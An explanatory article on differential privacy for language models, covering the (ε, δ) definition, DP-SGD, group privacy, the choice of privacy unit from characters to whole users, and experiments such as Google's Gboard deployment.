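# Formal guarantees for language models and the problem of defining what they protect

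## What does a differential privacy guarantee promise?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical definition of privacy for computations on data about people. A computation satisfies it if removing any one piece of the data would leave the probability of every result nearly unchanged. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published the definition in 2006. The US Census Bureau applied it to its 2020 census release, and Apple, Google, Meta and LinkedIn have also adopted it, as Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani recount in *Differential Privacy* (2024). Developers have since applied it to language models, where it is much less clear what "one piece of the data" should mean.

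A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers split a large body of writing into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and cut the tokens into fixed-length sequences that each serve as one training example. At every position in a sequence, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program measures the error in these predictions, called the loss, and computes a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change each of the network's parameters to reduce the loss. It then adjusts the parameters slightly in that direction and moves on to more sequences.

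A trained language model can continue text it has never seen. Often it can also reproduce particular text from its training data, an ability known as memorisation. Getting it to do so is called extraction. In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) distinguish both from membership inference, the attempt to work out whether a given record was in the training data. An attacker may succeed at membership inference without the model repeating a line of the record.

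### One row per patient

The definition of differential privacy comes from databases, where it is easiest to follow. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) starts from a table of hospital admissions in which each row holds one patient's demographics, medical history, insurance and payments. An analyst wants the average bill, and the hospital wants to publish it without revealing any patient's information. Since each patient has exactly one row, the hospital needs to hide individual rows.

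People in a dataset can often be identified even after their names are removed. In the mid-1990s a Massachusetts agency released health records of state employees without names, addresses or social security numbers. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought the Cambridge voter roll for $20 and compared it with the health records. Six people on the roll shared Governor William Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his zip code. This let her pick out the governor's medical records, which she sent to him.

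Publishing only exact averages also fails to protect privacy. Fioretto and colleagues imagine a firm that announces an average salary of $500,000 for its 25 employees, hires one more person, and updates the figure to $505,000. Anyone who sees both announcements can work out that the new employee earns $630,000, though neither announcement reveals this alone. They conclude that any safe method of release must involve randomness.

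DP fixes how much randomness is enough. Let M be a randomised algorithm, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one privacy unit, here one patient's row. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Having the row in the data can make any outcome at most e^ε times as probable as it would be without the row, plus a small δ, where e is about 2.718. The two datasets can swap places in the formula, so the limit applies in both directions. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the output has the same distribution for every dataset, which makes it perfectly private but useless. Larger values of ε allow more accurate answers but give weaker protection.

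In the worst case that the slack δ allows, as Ponomareva and colleagues explain, each record has a probability δ of triggering an output that reveals its presence with certainty. With n records, an attacker could then expect δn successes, so the usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n. The common algorithms that add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise do not fail this completely, but the convention remains.

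Two properties, post-processing and composition, make the definition practical. Post-processing means that nothing anyone later does with the output can weaken the guarantee, provided they do not go back to the original data. Composition means that two private computations on the same data are also private when taken together. In the simplest version of the rule, their ε values add up, and so do their δ values.

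### What counts as a neighbour

The definition compares only pairs of datasets, D and D′, that satisfy the neighbour relation. Specifying this relation requires deciding what counts as a unit, such as a row, a patient or a household, and how a unit may change between D and D′.

Under add-or-remove, the larger dataset contains one unit that the smaller lacks. This makes the dataset's size sensitive, which is awkward for some algorithms, so a zero-out relation replaces the unit with a blank record and keeps the size the same. Replace-one swaps one unit for any other. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses replace-one, while *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (Steinke and Steinke, 2025) uses add-or-remove and treats a replacement as two steps, a removal and an addition.

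Two papers that both report ε = 4 may offer guarantees of different strength, because one may consider adding or removing a record while the other considers replacing one. Suppose a computation sums values between −1 and 1. Adding or removing a value shifts the sum by at most 1, but replacing a −1 with a 1 shifts it by 2. A replace-one guarantee is therefore roughly twice as strong as an add-or-remove guarantee with the same ε.

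### ε as odds

When δ = 0, the factor e^ε limits how much the output can change an observer's odds that a particular unit was in the data. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output multiplies those odds by the probability of that output with the unit, divided by its probability without the unit. DP caps this ratio at e^ε, so an observer who starts from even odds can end up assigning a probability of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) to the unit having been in the data.

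| ε | Highest odds, starting from even | Highest certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 22,026 to 1 | 99.995% |

With ε = 2, the observer's suspicion can rise from 50% to at most about 88%, or fall to no less than about 12%, depending on the output. If it starts at 0.1%, it can rise only to about 0.7%.

On this reading, ε = 10 looks like almost no protection, and Ponomareva and colleagues concede that such guarantees "might seem dubious". They still call ε ≤ 10 a reasonable target for large models and ε ≤ 1 a strong one. Part of their defence is that someone trying to extract a passage of text has a far harder task than the observer in the definition and usually knows far less. That observer knows that the data was either exactly D or exactly D′ and only has to decide which. In one experiment they cite,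 training a language model at ε = 320, which is too large to limit the odds meaningfully, cut the success of extraction fifteenfold.

Even a guarantee with ε = 10 can protect against extraction. Suppose a customer's nine-digit account number appears in one training unit and nowhere else, and a model trained without that unit would produce the number in a given reply with probability one in a billion, the rate of blind guessing. Generating a reply is post-processing, so the guarantee covers it. A model trained with the unit therefore produces the number with probability at most 22,026 in a billion, or about 1 in 45,000, plus δ. This protection depends on the number appearing nowhere else.

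It also depends on the low starting probability. DP limits the difference that a unit makes, so it does not prevent a model from producing text that it would have produced without that unit. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani measured a similar gap in a small GPT-2 model under PAC privacy. This related definition bounds what an observer can infer from a system's outputs about which private records it used. They forced the system to memorise a test string. At a setting where membership inference did no better than chance, the system still emitted the string, at essentially the same rate whether or not the model then in use had memorised it.

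### Training with noise: DP-SGD

To release an average bill, the hospital can cap each bill and add noise in proportion to the cap. For a neural network, nobody has a useful bound on how far one training example can shift the final parameters, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) therefore limits the influence of each example at every training step. Its method, DP-SGD, changes ordinary stochastic gradient descent as follows.

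1. Sample. The program picks each training example independently with a small probability q.
2. Clip. It computes a separate gradient g for every example picked. If the length of g exceeds a threshold C, the program scales g down to length C; otherwise it leaves g alone.
3. Add noise. It sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divides by the expected number of examples. The parameters then move a step against this noisy average.
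4. Track the loss of privacy. A procedure called the privacy accountant adds up the cost of all the steps and reports a final ε for the chosen δ.

The guarantee depends on clipping each example's gradient to a length of at most C. Adding or removing one example then changes the sum of the gradients by at most C, and noise of scale σC obscures a change of that size. Many developers clip gradients for other reasons, but they usually do so after averaging, which would not bound any single example's contribution. Sampling also helps, because an example that isn't selected has no effect on that step. Ten years later, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) gives the same clipping and noise formulas.

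The choice of privacy accountant can substantially change the reported ε. Abadi and colleagues consider a run of 10,000 steps, each using 1% of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001. The best general theorem available to them gave ε ≈ 9.34, while their own accounting method gave ε ≈ 1.26. In odds, these are about 11,400 to 1 and 3.5 to 1, for the same run with the same noise. The reported ε is an upper bound, so a better proof can lower it without any change to the model.

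A proof can also rest on assumptions that the training run does not meet. The analysis above assumes that the program draws each example independently at every step, but most training systems shuffle the data once and work through it in fixed-size batches. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, many papers have shuffled the data but reported the stronger ε calculated for independent draws, a practice they trace to the 2016 paper's own experiments. When they wrote, it was still an open question whether shuffling protects equally well.

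DP-SGD takes more time and memory than ordinary training because it computes a separate gradient for each example, and the noise it adds reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, the best private model that Ponomareva and colleagues knew of in 2023 reached 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8 without extra data. The same network trained normally reached 76.8%. DP-SGD can also amplify existing biases, according to *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025).

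The reasoning about clipping applies whatever the clipped item contains. If the program clips the gradient of each example, the unit it protects is the example. To make the user the unit instead, the program can train a copy of the model for several steps on everything a sampled user contributed, clip the total change to length C, and add noise as before. Removing a user then changes the sum by at most C.

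When the basic version of DP-SGD is used on text, it clips the gradient from each sequence, so the guarantee protects one sequence, as in Google's VaultGemma model. Engineers usually choose the sequence length for speed and quality, but under DP, Ponomareva and colleagues write, this choice also "fundamentally controls the semantics of the DP guarantee". With the same ε of 2, a guarantee for 128-token sequences covers a longer stretch of text than one for 32-token sequences. A developer could also choose to protect a sentence, a document or all of one user's text.

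### Several units at once

The clipping argument assumes that all of a unit's data is in one clipped item. If the same account number appears in two sequences, each sequence's gradient is clipped to C separately, so together they can change the sum by up to 2C. DP still gives a weaker guarantee in this case, called group privacy, which follows from applying the definition repeatedly.

Take datasets D₀ and Dₖ that differ by k units, and change one unit at a time, so that every dataset in the chain D₀, D₁, …, Dₖ is a neighbour of the next. Write pᵢ for the probability that the output lands in S when the data is Dᵢ. The definition gives p₀ ≤ e^ε·p₁ + δ. It also gives p₁ ≤ e^ε·p₂ + δ, and substituting this into the first inequality yields p₀ ≤ e^(2ε)·p₂ + δ(1 + e^ε). After k substitutions,

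p₀ ≤ e^(kε)·pₖ + δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

The bracket is a geometric series, which sums to (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). An algorithm that is (ε, δ)-DP for one unit is therefore (kε, δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1))-DP for a group of k units.

Both ε and δ get worse quickly when the guarantee has to cover several units together, because ε is in an exponent. If ε = 2 and δ is one in a million for one unit, ε is 4 for two units and 8 for four. At eight units the new δ exceeds 1, so the inequality holds for any algorithm. The protection for the account number weakens even faster. At ε = 10, the probability of extracting it was at most about 1 in 45,000 if it occurred in a single unit. If it occurs in two units, the cap rises to roughly one half, and with three there is no cap. Ponomareva and colleagues consider a user who may contribute up to 20 examples to a model trained at ε = 2 per example, which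 gives the user an ε of 40. They suggest lowering the limit on contributions or training with user-level DP from the start.

The group privacy formula gives a bound, which can be pessimistic. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) shows that a pair (ε, δ) is too coarse to track group privacy exactly. It instead measures privacy with a curve, or in the Gaussian case with a single number μ that becomes kμ for k units. This finer accounting can tighten the bound, but the guarantee still weakens as the group grows, because a change to many units is always easier to detect than a change to one.

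The derivation needed only a chain of neighbours, not any fact about patients, sequences or users, so *Private Counting of Distinct and k-Occurring Items in Time Windows* (2022) states the result for "any neighboring relationship". The definition of differential privacy also leaves open which datasets count as neighbours. Abadi and colleagues describe adjacency between datasets as "application-specific", and the glossary entry for *event-level privacy* from NIST, the US standards agency, covers neighbouring databases that differ in one event, such as a single transaction.

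Suppose instead that the hospital had given each visit its own row. The same algorithm with the same noise would have the same ε, and the proof would still be valid, but the guarantee would now hide a single visit. A patient with thirty visits would have only the group guarantee for thirty units, which at ε = 2 means ε = 60. Whether people want the visit or the patient hidden depends on the hospital and its patients. The proof assumes an answer and can't establish whether it is right.

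## Which units have been used for text, and what does each protect?

Researchers have applied DP to pieces of text as small as a character and as large as a document. Scrambling methods, which mostly work on characters or words, alter a text on the writer's own device so that a company or another reader receives only the scrambled version. In private training, which works on sentences, sequences or documents, a developer collects the original texts and trains a model on them with a method such as DP-SGD.

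An invented email will show what each unit covers:

> Dear Tom, the results came back on Friday. I have lymphoma. Chemotherapy starts on Monday, so I will miss the wedding. Please keep this from Mum. Much love, Ana Kowalczyk

The email has 30 words. One of them names Ana's illness, and "chemotherapy" gives much of it away.

### Characters

Scrambling methods usually satisfy local DP, which doesn't require a trusted hospital or company to hold the data. Each person's input counts as a separate dataset, and every possible input is a neighbour of every other. At the character level, the input is a single character, so the guarantee limits how well a reader can tell whether a scrambled character was originally an "l", a "q" or a "7".

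*Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that scrambles prompts in this way before sending them to a remote language model. The program keeps each character with probability e^ε/(93 + e^ε) and otherwise replaces it at random with one of the other 93 printable characters. The remote model then repairs the text as well as it can and carries out the task, such as writing a summary. The method relies on the model being able to guess common words from context but not rare strings such as surnames.

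At ε = 5.5, each letter of "lymphoma" survives with a probability of about 72%, and all eight survive about 8% of the time. The privacy costs of the letters add up, so the word as a whole has an ε of 8 × 5.5 = 44. On a collection of 1,304 medical records, GPT-4o mini restored the following shares of words:

| ε per character | Sensitive words restored | Other words restored |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01% | 5% |
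| 5 | 6% | 43% |
| 5.5 | 18% | 70% |
| 7 | 74% | 92% |

A second attempt at restoration helped little, raising the share of sensitive words at ε = 5.5 from 17.9% to 19.3%.

In this experiment, though, "sensitive" meant identifiers such as names, addresses, phone numbers and record numbers, so a diagnosis counted as an ordinary word. In Ana's email, the model would probably lose "Kowalczyk" but restore "lymphoma", with "results" and "chemotherapy" as clues. That might protect her enough if no reader knew who had sent the email, but a chatbot company with her account details would know.

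Arachchige and colleagues intend common words to have this weaker protection, because the summary would otherwise be useless. They explain the weakness with the example of a family of ten who either all have a disease or all lack it. Even if each member randomises their own answer, the ten answers together show whether the family has the disease. The letters of a common word are related in a similar way.

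### Words and tokens

Word-level methods replace whole words. A typical method looks up a word's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, adds random noise to it, and outputs a word whose embedding is close to the result. "Lymphoma" might become "melanoma" or, with more noise, "harbour". The guarantee applies to any pair of words that could have stood in that position.

Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022), in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, worked out what this implies for a complete text. Suppose the program scrambles each of n words independently. Let pᵢ be the probability that it turns the i-th word of one text into a particular output word, and let pᵢ′ be the same probability for another text. For each word, DP gives pᵢ ≤ e^ε·pᵢ′. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities for its words, so

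p₁p₂…pₙ ≤ e^(nε)·p₁′p₂′…pₙ′.

A text of n words therefore has a total budget of nε. Ana's email has 30 words, so ε = 1 per word gives ε = 30 for the whole email, which allows odds of about ten trillion to one.

If two texts differ in only one word, the factor between them is still e^ε. Word-level DP handles this case well, but it offers Ana little, because a reader who has the other 29 words can already guess the illness from "chemotherapy". DP limits only what the scrambled word adds to that guess.

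The guarantee also doesn't hide a text's length. These programs output exactly as many words as they receive, so a 30-word email always produces a 30-word result and a 29-word email never does. The DP inequality could hold between those two emails only with δ = 1. Mattern and colleagues note that designers avoid the problem by restricting the guarantee to texts of equal length.

Many word-level methods use a relaxed definition, metric DP, in which the factor is e^(ε·d) and d is the distance between the two texts. This gives similar words stronger protection than dissimilar ones. The usual distance between texts adds up the distances between words at each position, so it tends to grow with length while the reported ε stays the same. Mattern and colleagues compare "Today I feel great" with "I feel great today", then add "and will get a coffee" to both. The difference in writing style is the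 same in both pairs, but the longer pair is likely to be further apart, so the guarantee permits a larger difference in output. They conclude that metric DP hides the budget's growth inside the distance term.

The scrambled text also reads badly. In the paper's test of one such method, 17.3% of words changed part of speech at ε = 8, and 7.8% did at ε = 10. Yet the word order stays the same, and earlier research had shown that sentence structure alone can identify an author. The paper proposes having a language model paraphrase the whole text instead.

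A newer method, *STAMP* (Tian, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026), groups tokens by whether they are sensitive and whether they matter to the task, and sets their budgets accordingly. Tokens that are sensitive but irrelevant get the most noise. For example, "lymphoma" could get the smallest budget when someone asks when Ana will be away, and twice that budget when the question is about her illness. This requires a detector that marks the diagnosis as sensitive, and one built for names, dates and identifiers could miss it. The budgets still add up over the text, and the guarantee for a whole text applies only to comparisons with texts that have the same pattern of token groups.

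A formal guarantee for a small unit can have wider practical benefits. *DP-Forward* (2023) adds noise as text passes through a language model. One version treats two sequences as neighbours if they differ in a single token, so its proof covers only one token. In experiments, this version also made membership inference on entire sequences less effective, but that result is limited to the attacks tested.

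### Can a language model undo the scrambling?

Word-level programs scramble each word separately, so the surviving words can help a reader guess the missing ones. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues, 2025) tested how far language models could exploit this. The researchers applied four scrambling methods to 17,295 Yelp reviews, 709 posts from a mental health forum and 12,283 Enron emails.

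They gave every text in a collection the same guarantee by multiplying a per-word ε by the average text length, then dividing that total among the words of each text. Enron emails averaged 77 words, so ε = 1 per word gave each email a total ε of 77. At the most lenient setting, ε = 20 per word, the total was 1,541 for an email and 6,098 for a forum post.

The attacker in this study knows the scrambling method and its ε, scrambles three similar texts, and shows a language model the three before-and-after pairs. The model then tries to restore the target texts. The researchers measured how close the results came to the originals in meaning, and whether a classifier could identify the author. A "static" classifier learned from ordinary text, while an "adaptive" one learned from text scrambled in the same way as its target. For an early method called CMP and restoration by GPT-4o mini, the classifiers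 attributed these percentages of Enron emails correctly:

| ε per word | ε per email | Static: scrambled → restored | Adaptive: scrambled → restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 7.0 → 9.9 | 20.9 → 12.7 |
| 10 | 770 | 11.9 → 23.1 | 28.4 → 25.5 |
| 20 | 1,541 | 14.7 → 29.5 | 33.3 → 31.2 |

The static classifier reached 38.0% on the original emails. Restoration roughly doubled its success at the two larger budgets but made the adaptive classifier slightly worse. On Yelp reviews at ε = 1 per word, GPT-4o mini's rewriting cut the adaptive classifier's success from 73.5% to 25.6%, probably because it replaced the reviewers' style with its own. Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore suggest that people who scramble texts also have a language model rewrite the scrambled versions before release. Rewriting is post-processing, so it does not weaken the formal guarantee.

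The forum posts are closest to Ana's email, but they give less clear evidence. The adaptive classifier did no better than always naming the most frequent author, and neither did the static classifier on the original posts, so this part of the test is weak evidence about privacy. At ε = 1 per word, Llama 3.3 raised the average similarity in meaning between scrambled and original posts from 0.08 to 0.41, out of a maximum of 1. But matching a particular post to its original became no easier, so Llama may simply have written plausible posts about mental health. The study did not measure how often a model recovered a specific fact such as a diagnosis.

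### Sentences

Private training leaves the text itself unchanged. If the unit is a sentence, neighbouring datasets are two training sets that are identical except that one contains an extra sentence. The guarantee hides whether "I have lymphoma." was in the data, but "Chemotherapy starts on Monday, so I will miss the wedding" is a separate unit. Group privacy extends the guarantee to the two sentences together, but with ε doubled.

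Machine translation systems usually learn from pairs of sentences, so their training data is already divided into sentence-level units. Vu, Igamberdiev and Habernal (2024), in *Granularity is crucial when applying differential privacy to text*, argue that this unit is wrong for conversations, where a customer's name can recur in several sentences. They trained the same translation model, mLongT5, both with single sentences as the unit and with whole dialogues or speeches.

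| Dataset | Content | Sentences | Documents | ε values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSD | Invented business dialogues, Japanese to English | 20,000 | 670 | 400, 40, 10, 1 |
| MAIA | Real customer support chats, German to English | 13,380 | 355 | 990, 99, 10, 1 |
| Europarl | European Parliament speeches, German to English | 1,454,229 | 143,706 | 3130, 313, 10, 1 |

The researchers also trained each model without DP. They inserted invented personal details into the MAIA chats because the customer support company had already removed the real ones.

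The largest ε values come from roughly converting sentence-level guarantees to document-level ones. The longest MAIA chat has 99 utterances, so ε = 1 per sentence would become ε = 99 for the chat. This conversion ignores δ, which the group privacy formula multiplies by more than 10^42 for 99 units at ε = 1. Sentence-level privacy therefore gives no useful guarantee for a chat of that length, so Vu and colleagues had to train with documents as the unit.

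Protecting whole documents instead of single sentences greatly reduced translation quality, as measured by BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. On single sentences from MAIA at ε = 10, the sentence-level model scored about 35, while all the document-level models scored poorly. On BSD, the sentence-level model led the best document-level model by about 10 points at the larger ε values. On Europarl, a document-level model trained directly with DP-SGD did not produce usable translations at any ε. With 355 documents instead of 13,380 sentences, each unit has more influence on the model, so the same ε requires more noise. Training first on a large public translation dataset without DP helped but did not close the gap.

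The researchers tested privacy with a membership inference attack that labels a sentence as training data if the model's loss on it is low. They then measured the share of personal details that appeared in correctly labelled training sentences. For the sentence-level model on MAIA, this was about 80% without DP and 40% at ε = 10. For document-level models, it was under 25% without DP and zero with it. The results on BSD were less clear-cut. Without DP, the document-level model with extra public training exposed slightly more than the sentence-level one, at around 75%.

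These results overstate the advantage of using the document as the unit. A model that translates badly has learned little from its data, so it has little to leak. The attack also took its threshold from the sentence-level model's average training loss, so a document-level model with higher losses everywhere would pass whether or not it had memorised anything. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that their attack ignores the links between sentences in a document, which were the reason for changing the unit. A better argument for documents is that, by definition, only the document-level guarantee covers a name or diagnosis that recurs within one conversation.

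### Fixed-length sequences

Most large language models are trained on fixed-length sequences of tokens, which need not begin or end where a text does. When the sequence is the unit of protection, neighbouring datasets differ in one sequence. Suppose Ana's email is 40 tokens long, and the training program joins all its texts end to end and cuts the result into sequences of equal length. If the sequences have 32 tokens, the email always spans two or three of them. If they have 128, it fits into one about 70% of the time and otherwise spans two. At ε = 2 per sequence, the whole email therefore has an ε of 4 or 6 with 32-token sequences and 2 or 4 with 128-token sequences.

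The gap between the two lengths, which Ponomareva and colleagues warned about, widens for longer passages. Text that exactly fills one 128-token sequence can fill four 32-token sequences, which raises its ε from 2 to 8.

Shorter sequences also make a low ε easier to reach. A dataset of 128 million tokens yields one million sequences of 128 tokens or four million of 32. If the program draws the same number of sequences at each step, each shorter sequence is a quarter as likely to be picked, so the privacy accountant computes a smaller ε for the same noise. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu et al., 2025), a guide to private synthetic data, describes the same effect when developers split articles into paragraphs. The split makes the dataset artificially larger and the smaller units easier to protect, but it weakens the guarantee for each article.

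A developer can change the privacy unit without meaning to. If engineers lengthen a model's context, the amount of text it can handle at once, and train on longer sequences to match, the unit grows too. They may also pack several short texts into one sequence to avoid wasting computation on padding, as Google did for VaultGemma. DP-SGD then clips one gradient for the whole sequence.

Packing can cause several problems, depending on how the program does it:

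- If the model can use one packed text to predict another, the texts no longer have separate effects on the gradient. The developer has to adjust the privacy calculation before claiming a guarantee for each original text.
- If the program joins texts and then splits them at a fixed length, one text can end up in two sequences. The guarantee for that text then needs group privacy or another correction.
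- If the program packs similar texts together, adding one text can change how it groups the others. Several clipped gradients may then change at once.

Packing joins texts into one stream and splits it into sequences, so removing Ana's email moves all the later text forward and changes every later sequence. Replacing the email with a blank of the same length, as in the zero-out relation, avoids this. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend that developers who use standard private training software to make synthetic text turn packing off.

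### Whole documents

When the unit is a document, neighbouring datasets differ in one whole email, review or article. *Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text* (2023) uses this unit for Yelp and IMDB reviews. The method combines the losses from all token predictions in a review into one loss, and DP-SGD clips the gradient of that loss. The guarantee therefore covers any change to the review, including its removal.

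For Ana, this is the first unit that reliably covers "lymphoma" and "chemotherapy" together, along with her name, the date and the request to keep the news from her mother. It does not cover a reply in which Tom quotes her email, or her message telling her manager why she needs time off. If the diagnosis appears in all three emails, the group privacy guarantee for it has three times the original ε. User-level DP would put everything Ana wrote into one unit, and secret-level DP would also include what Tom wrote about her illness.

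A larger unit isn't always practical. In *Synopsis*, Xiao, Gorelick and colleagues (2025) built a system that lets journalists count messages on a given topic in donated WhatsApp chats without reading them. They rejected words, tokens and sentences as units because protecting only those would still reveal a lot about individual messages. They also decided against using the user as the unit, because a few people send a very large number of messages. Hiding everything such a person sent would take so much noise that the counts would be useless, and these senders are often the people journalists are investigating. The system therefore protects one message at a time, so someone who sends hundreds has much weaker protection overall.

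Xiao and colleagues explain their choice at length, which is unusual. In their 2025 guide, Ponomareva and colleagues report that most papers on private synthetic text do not discuss the privacy unit. They infer that the unit in these papers is a single training example, but an example could be a paragraph in one paper and a full article in another. They call comparisons of performance across such units "largely meaningless" and ask developers to publish any compromises they made over the unit along with their data. Without that information, a reader must find out how the training program divided the text before clipping to know what a reported ε covers.

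## What does it take to protect everything one user wrote?

Suppose a company trains a model on its customers' messages with example-level DP, and each message is one example. One customer has sent 2 messages and another has sent 200. The company chooses ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is stricter than almost any guarantee for a language model. Group privacy then gives the two customers the following protection:

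| | 2 messages | 200 messages |
|---|---|---|
| ε for all of them together | 0.2 | 20 |
| δ for all of them together | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.46 |
| Highest odds, starting from even | 1.2 to 1 | 485 million to 1 |
| Highest certainty | 55% | over 99.9999% |

The last two rows ignore δ. An observer learns almost nothing about whether the first customer's messages were in the data. For the second customer, the bound allows the observer to be nearly certain, and a δ of 0.46 would make the guarantee close to worthless even if ε were small.

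Real collections can be more uneven than this. In the Enron emails, the median sender had 2 training records and the most prolific had 5,049 (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*).

### Making the user the unit

McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, brought user-level DP to language models. In their definition, every training example belongs to a user, and two datasets are neighbours if adding or removing all of one user's examples turns one into the other. Ana's protected unit now includes her message to her manager as well as her email to Tom.

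The researchers had phone keyboards in mind, where someone may type the same sensitive phrase many times. Every typed word contributes to training, so one person can supply thousands of examples, and the researchers judged it "prohibitive" to reach user-level DP through group privacy. Instead, they clipped the total change that each user's text made to the model.

They tested it by training a small model, with 1.35 million parameters, on posts by 763,430 Reddit users, using 1,600 tokens from each. Without DP, the model's first guess at the next word was right 17.5% of the time. With ε = 4.6 and δ = 10⁻⁹ it did equally well, but training took about 60 times as much computation, mainly because each round used 5,000 users instead of 100. Averaging over more users shrinks each one's share of the result, so less noise is needed to hide it.

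To save computation, the researchers trained with 100 users per round instead of 5,000, keeping the noise the same, and calculated the ε that 5,000 users per round would give. As a check, they compared runs with 100 and 1,250 users per round at another noise level and found almost identical accuracy.

### Google's keyboard

Google has since used user-level DP in Gboard, its phone keyboard, for the models that suggest words and correct typing. It trained them with federated learning, in which each phone computes an update from its own text and sends the server only that update. The phone clips the update, and the server adds noise when it combines thousands of updates.

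A phone can take part in training only when it is charging and on Wi-Fi, so the server cannot draw phones at random the way the usual analysis of DP-SGD requires. Gboard uses a variant called DP-FTRL, which adds noise that partly cancels out over later rounds. Its guarantee depends on how many times each phone takes part and how many rounds pass in between. A timer on the phone enforces a minimum wait.

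The first Gboard model with a formal guarantee, for Spanish in Spain, had ε = 8.9 in 2022. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, reported more than 30 models with ε between 0.994 and 13.69, all at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and called this the largest known deployment of user-level DP.

The two models for Portuguese speakers were at opposite ends of that range. The Brazilian model had ε = 0.994, with over 12,000 phones in each round and at most two contributions from any phone, while the model for Portugal had ε = 13.69. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) estimates that Google could draw on 16.6 million phones in Brazil but only 830,000 in Portugal, where a single phone could take part up to eight times. A newer algorithm also helped the Brazilian model, but a user's protection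 still depends heavily on how many other people contribute.

Google has now moved some of this training off the phones. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted text that only secure server hardware can decrypt. That hardware runs only programs that Google has listed in a public log, so outsiders can inspect how the training enforces DP. Such hardware does have known security weaknesses. Because the text arrives before training starts, the program can also space out each phone's contributions. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, the maximum number of times any phone contributed fell from eight to three.

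In a live test, the new English model matched the existing one on typing speed and on how often people changed its suggestions. It took three weeks to train instead of two months, and its privacy loss on the zCDP scale was 0.215 instead of 0.641. ε does not shrink in proportion to zCDP. Judging by the conversions that Xu and colleagues published for earlier models, it fell from about 7.5 to a little over 4.

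### Sampling examples or sampling users

A company that holds all the text in a data centre has more freedom, because it can draw either examples or users at random. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches.

To sample examples, the training program works as follows:

1. Before training, it keeps at most G randomly chosen examples from each user and discards the rest.
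2. It runs ordinary DP-SGD on the rest, picking examples at random and clipping each one's gradient to length C.
3. The privacy accountant calculates an ε that covers all G of a user's examples together.

To sample users, it changes DP-SGD itself:

1. At each step, it picks each user independently with a small probability.
2. It draws up to G examples from each chosen user and averages their gradients.
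3. It clips this average to length C, so the user's whole contribution to the step is at most C.
4. It adds up the users' contributions, adds noise and updates the model. Each user now counts as one unit, so ordinary accounting gives a user-level ε.

The second method can draw different examples from a user at every step, so no text is permanently excluded. The first method needs fewer changes to existing software, but it used to require far too much noise, because the general group privacy formula gives a very loose bound when G is large. Charles and colleagues worked out how many of a user's examples are likely to fall into the same batch, which is usually far fewer than G. With their exact calculation, ε grows almost in proportion to G.

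Sampling users works best when each user's examples are varied. Their gradients partly cancel out when averaged, so the program can use a lower clipping threshold and add less noise. If all of a user's gradients point the same way, averaging doesn't help, and sampling examples is better in theory.

Charles and colleagues tested both methods by fine-tuning (further training) an existing 350-million-parameter model on two datasets. One held 135.8 million examples from 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The other, CC-News, held 708,241 news articles. They gave both methods the same amount of computation and varied ε from 1 to 64 on Stack Overflow and from 1 to 32 on CC-News.

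On Stack Overflow, sampling users did at least as well as sampling examples in every setting, with the largest advantage at low ε and high computing budgets. It also did better in many of the CC-News settings. The 2024 paper reports that sampling users had its clearest gains on CC-News with a large budget or a small ε (stricter privacy), but Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, list stricter privacy as a case where sampling examples did better. Both report that sampling users benefits from more computation. Both methods improved on the model without fine-tuning.

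The ε values in these experiments are useful for comparing the methods, but they aren't guarantees for the people in the data. For CC-News, the researchers set the noise as though the dataset had ten times as many contributors. They also shuffled the data but calculated ε as if they had used independent draws. Charles and colleagues cite newer work showing that this mismatch can overstate the protection, and they advise against reporting such values for sensitive data.

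### What privacy costs in accuracy

Chua and colleagues ran a similar comparison with GPT-2 small (125 million parameters). They fine-tuned it on Enron emails, treating each sender as a unit, and on BookSum, a collection of book summaries. The table gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better.

| ε | Enron, sampling examples | Enron, sampling users | BookSum, sampling examples | BookSum, sampling users |
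|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 | 27.50 | 27.43 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 | 27.41 | 27.29 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 | 27.17 | 27.15 |
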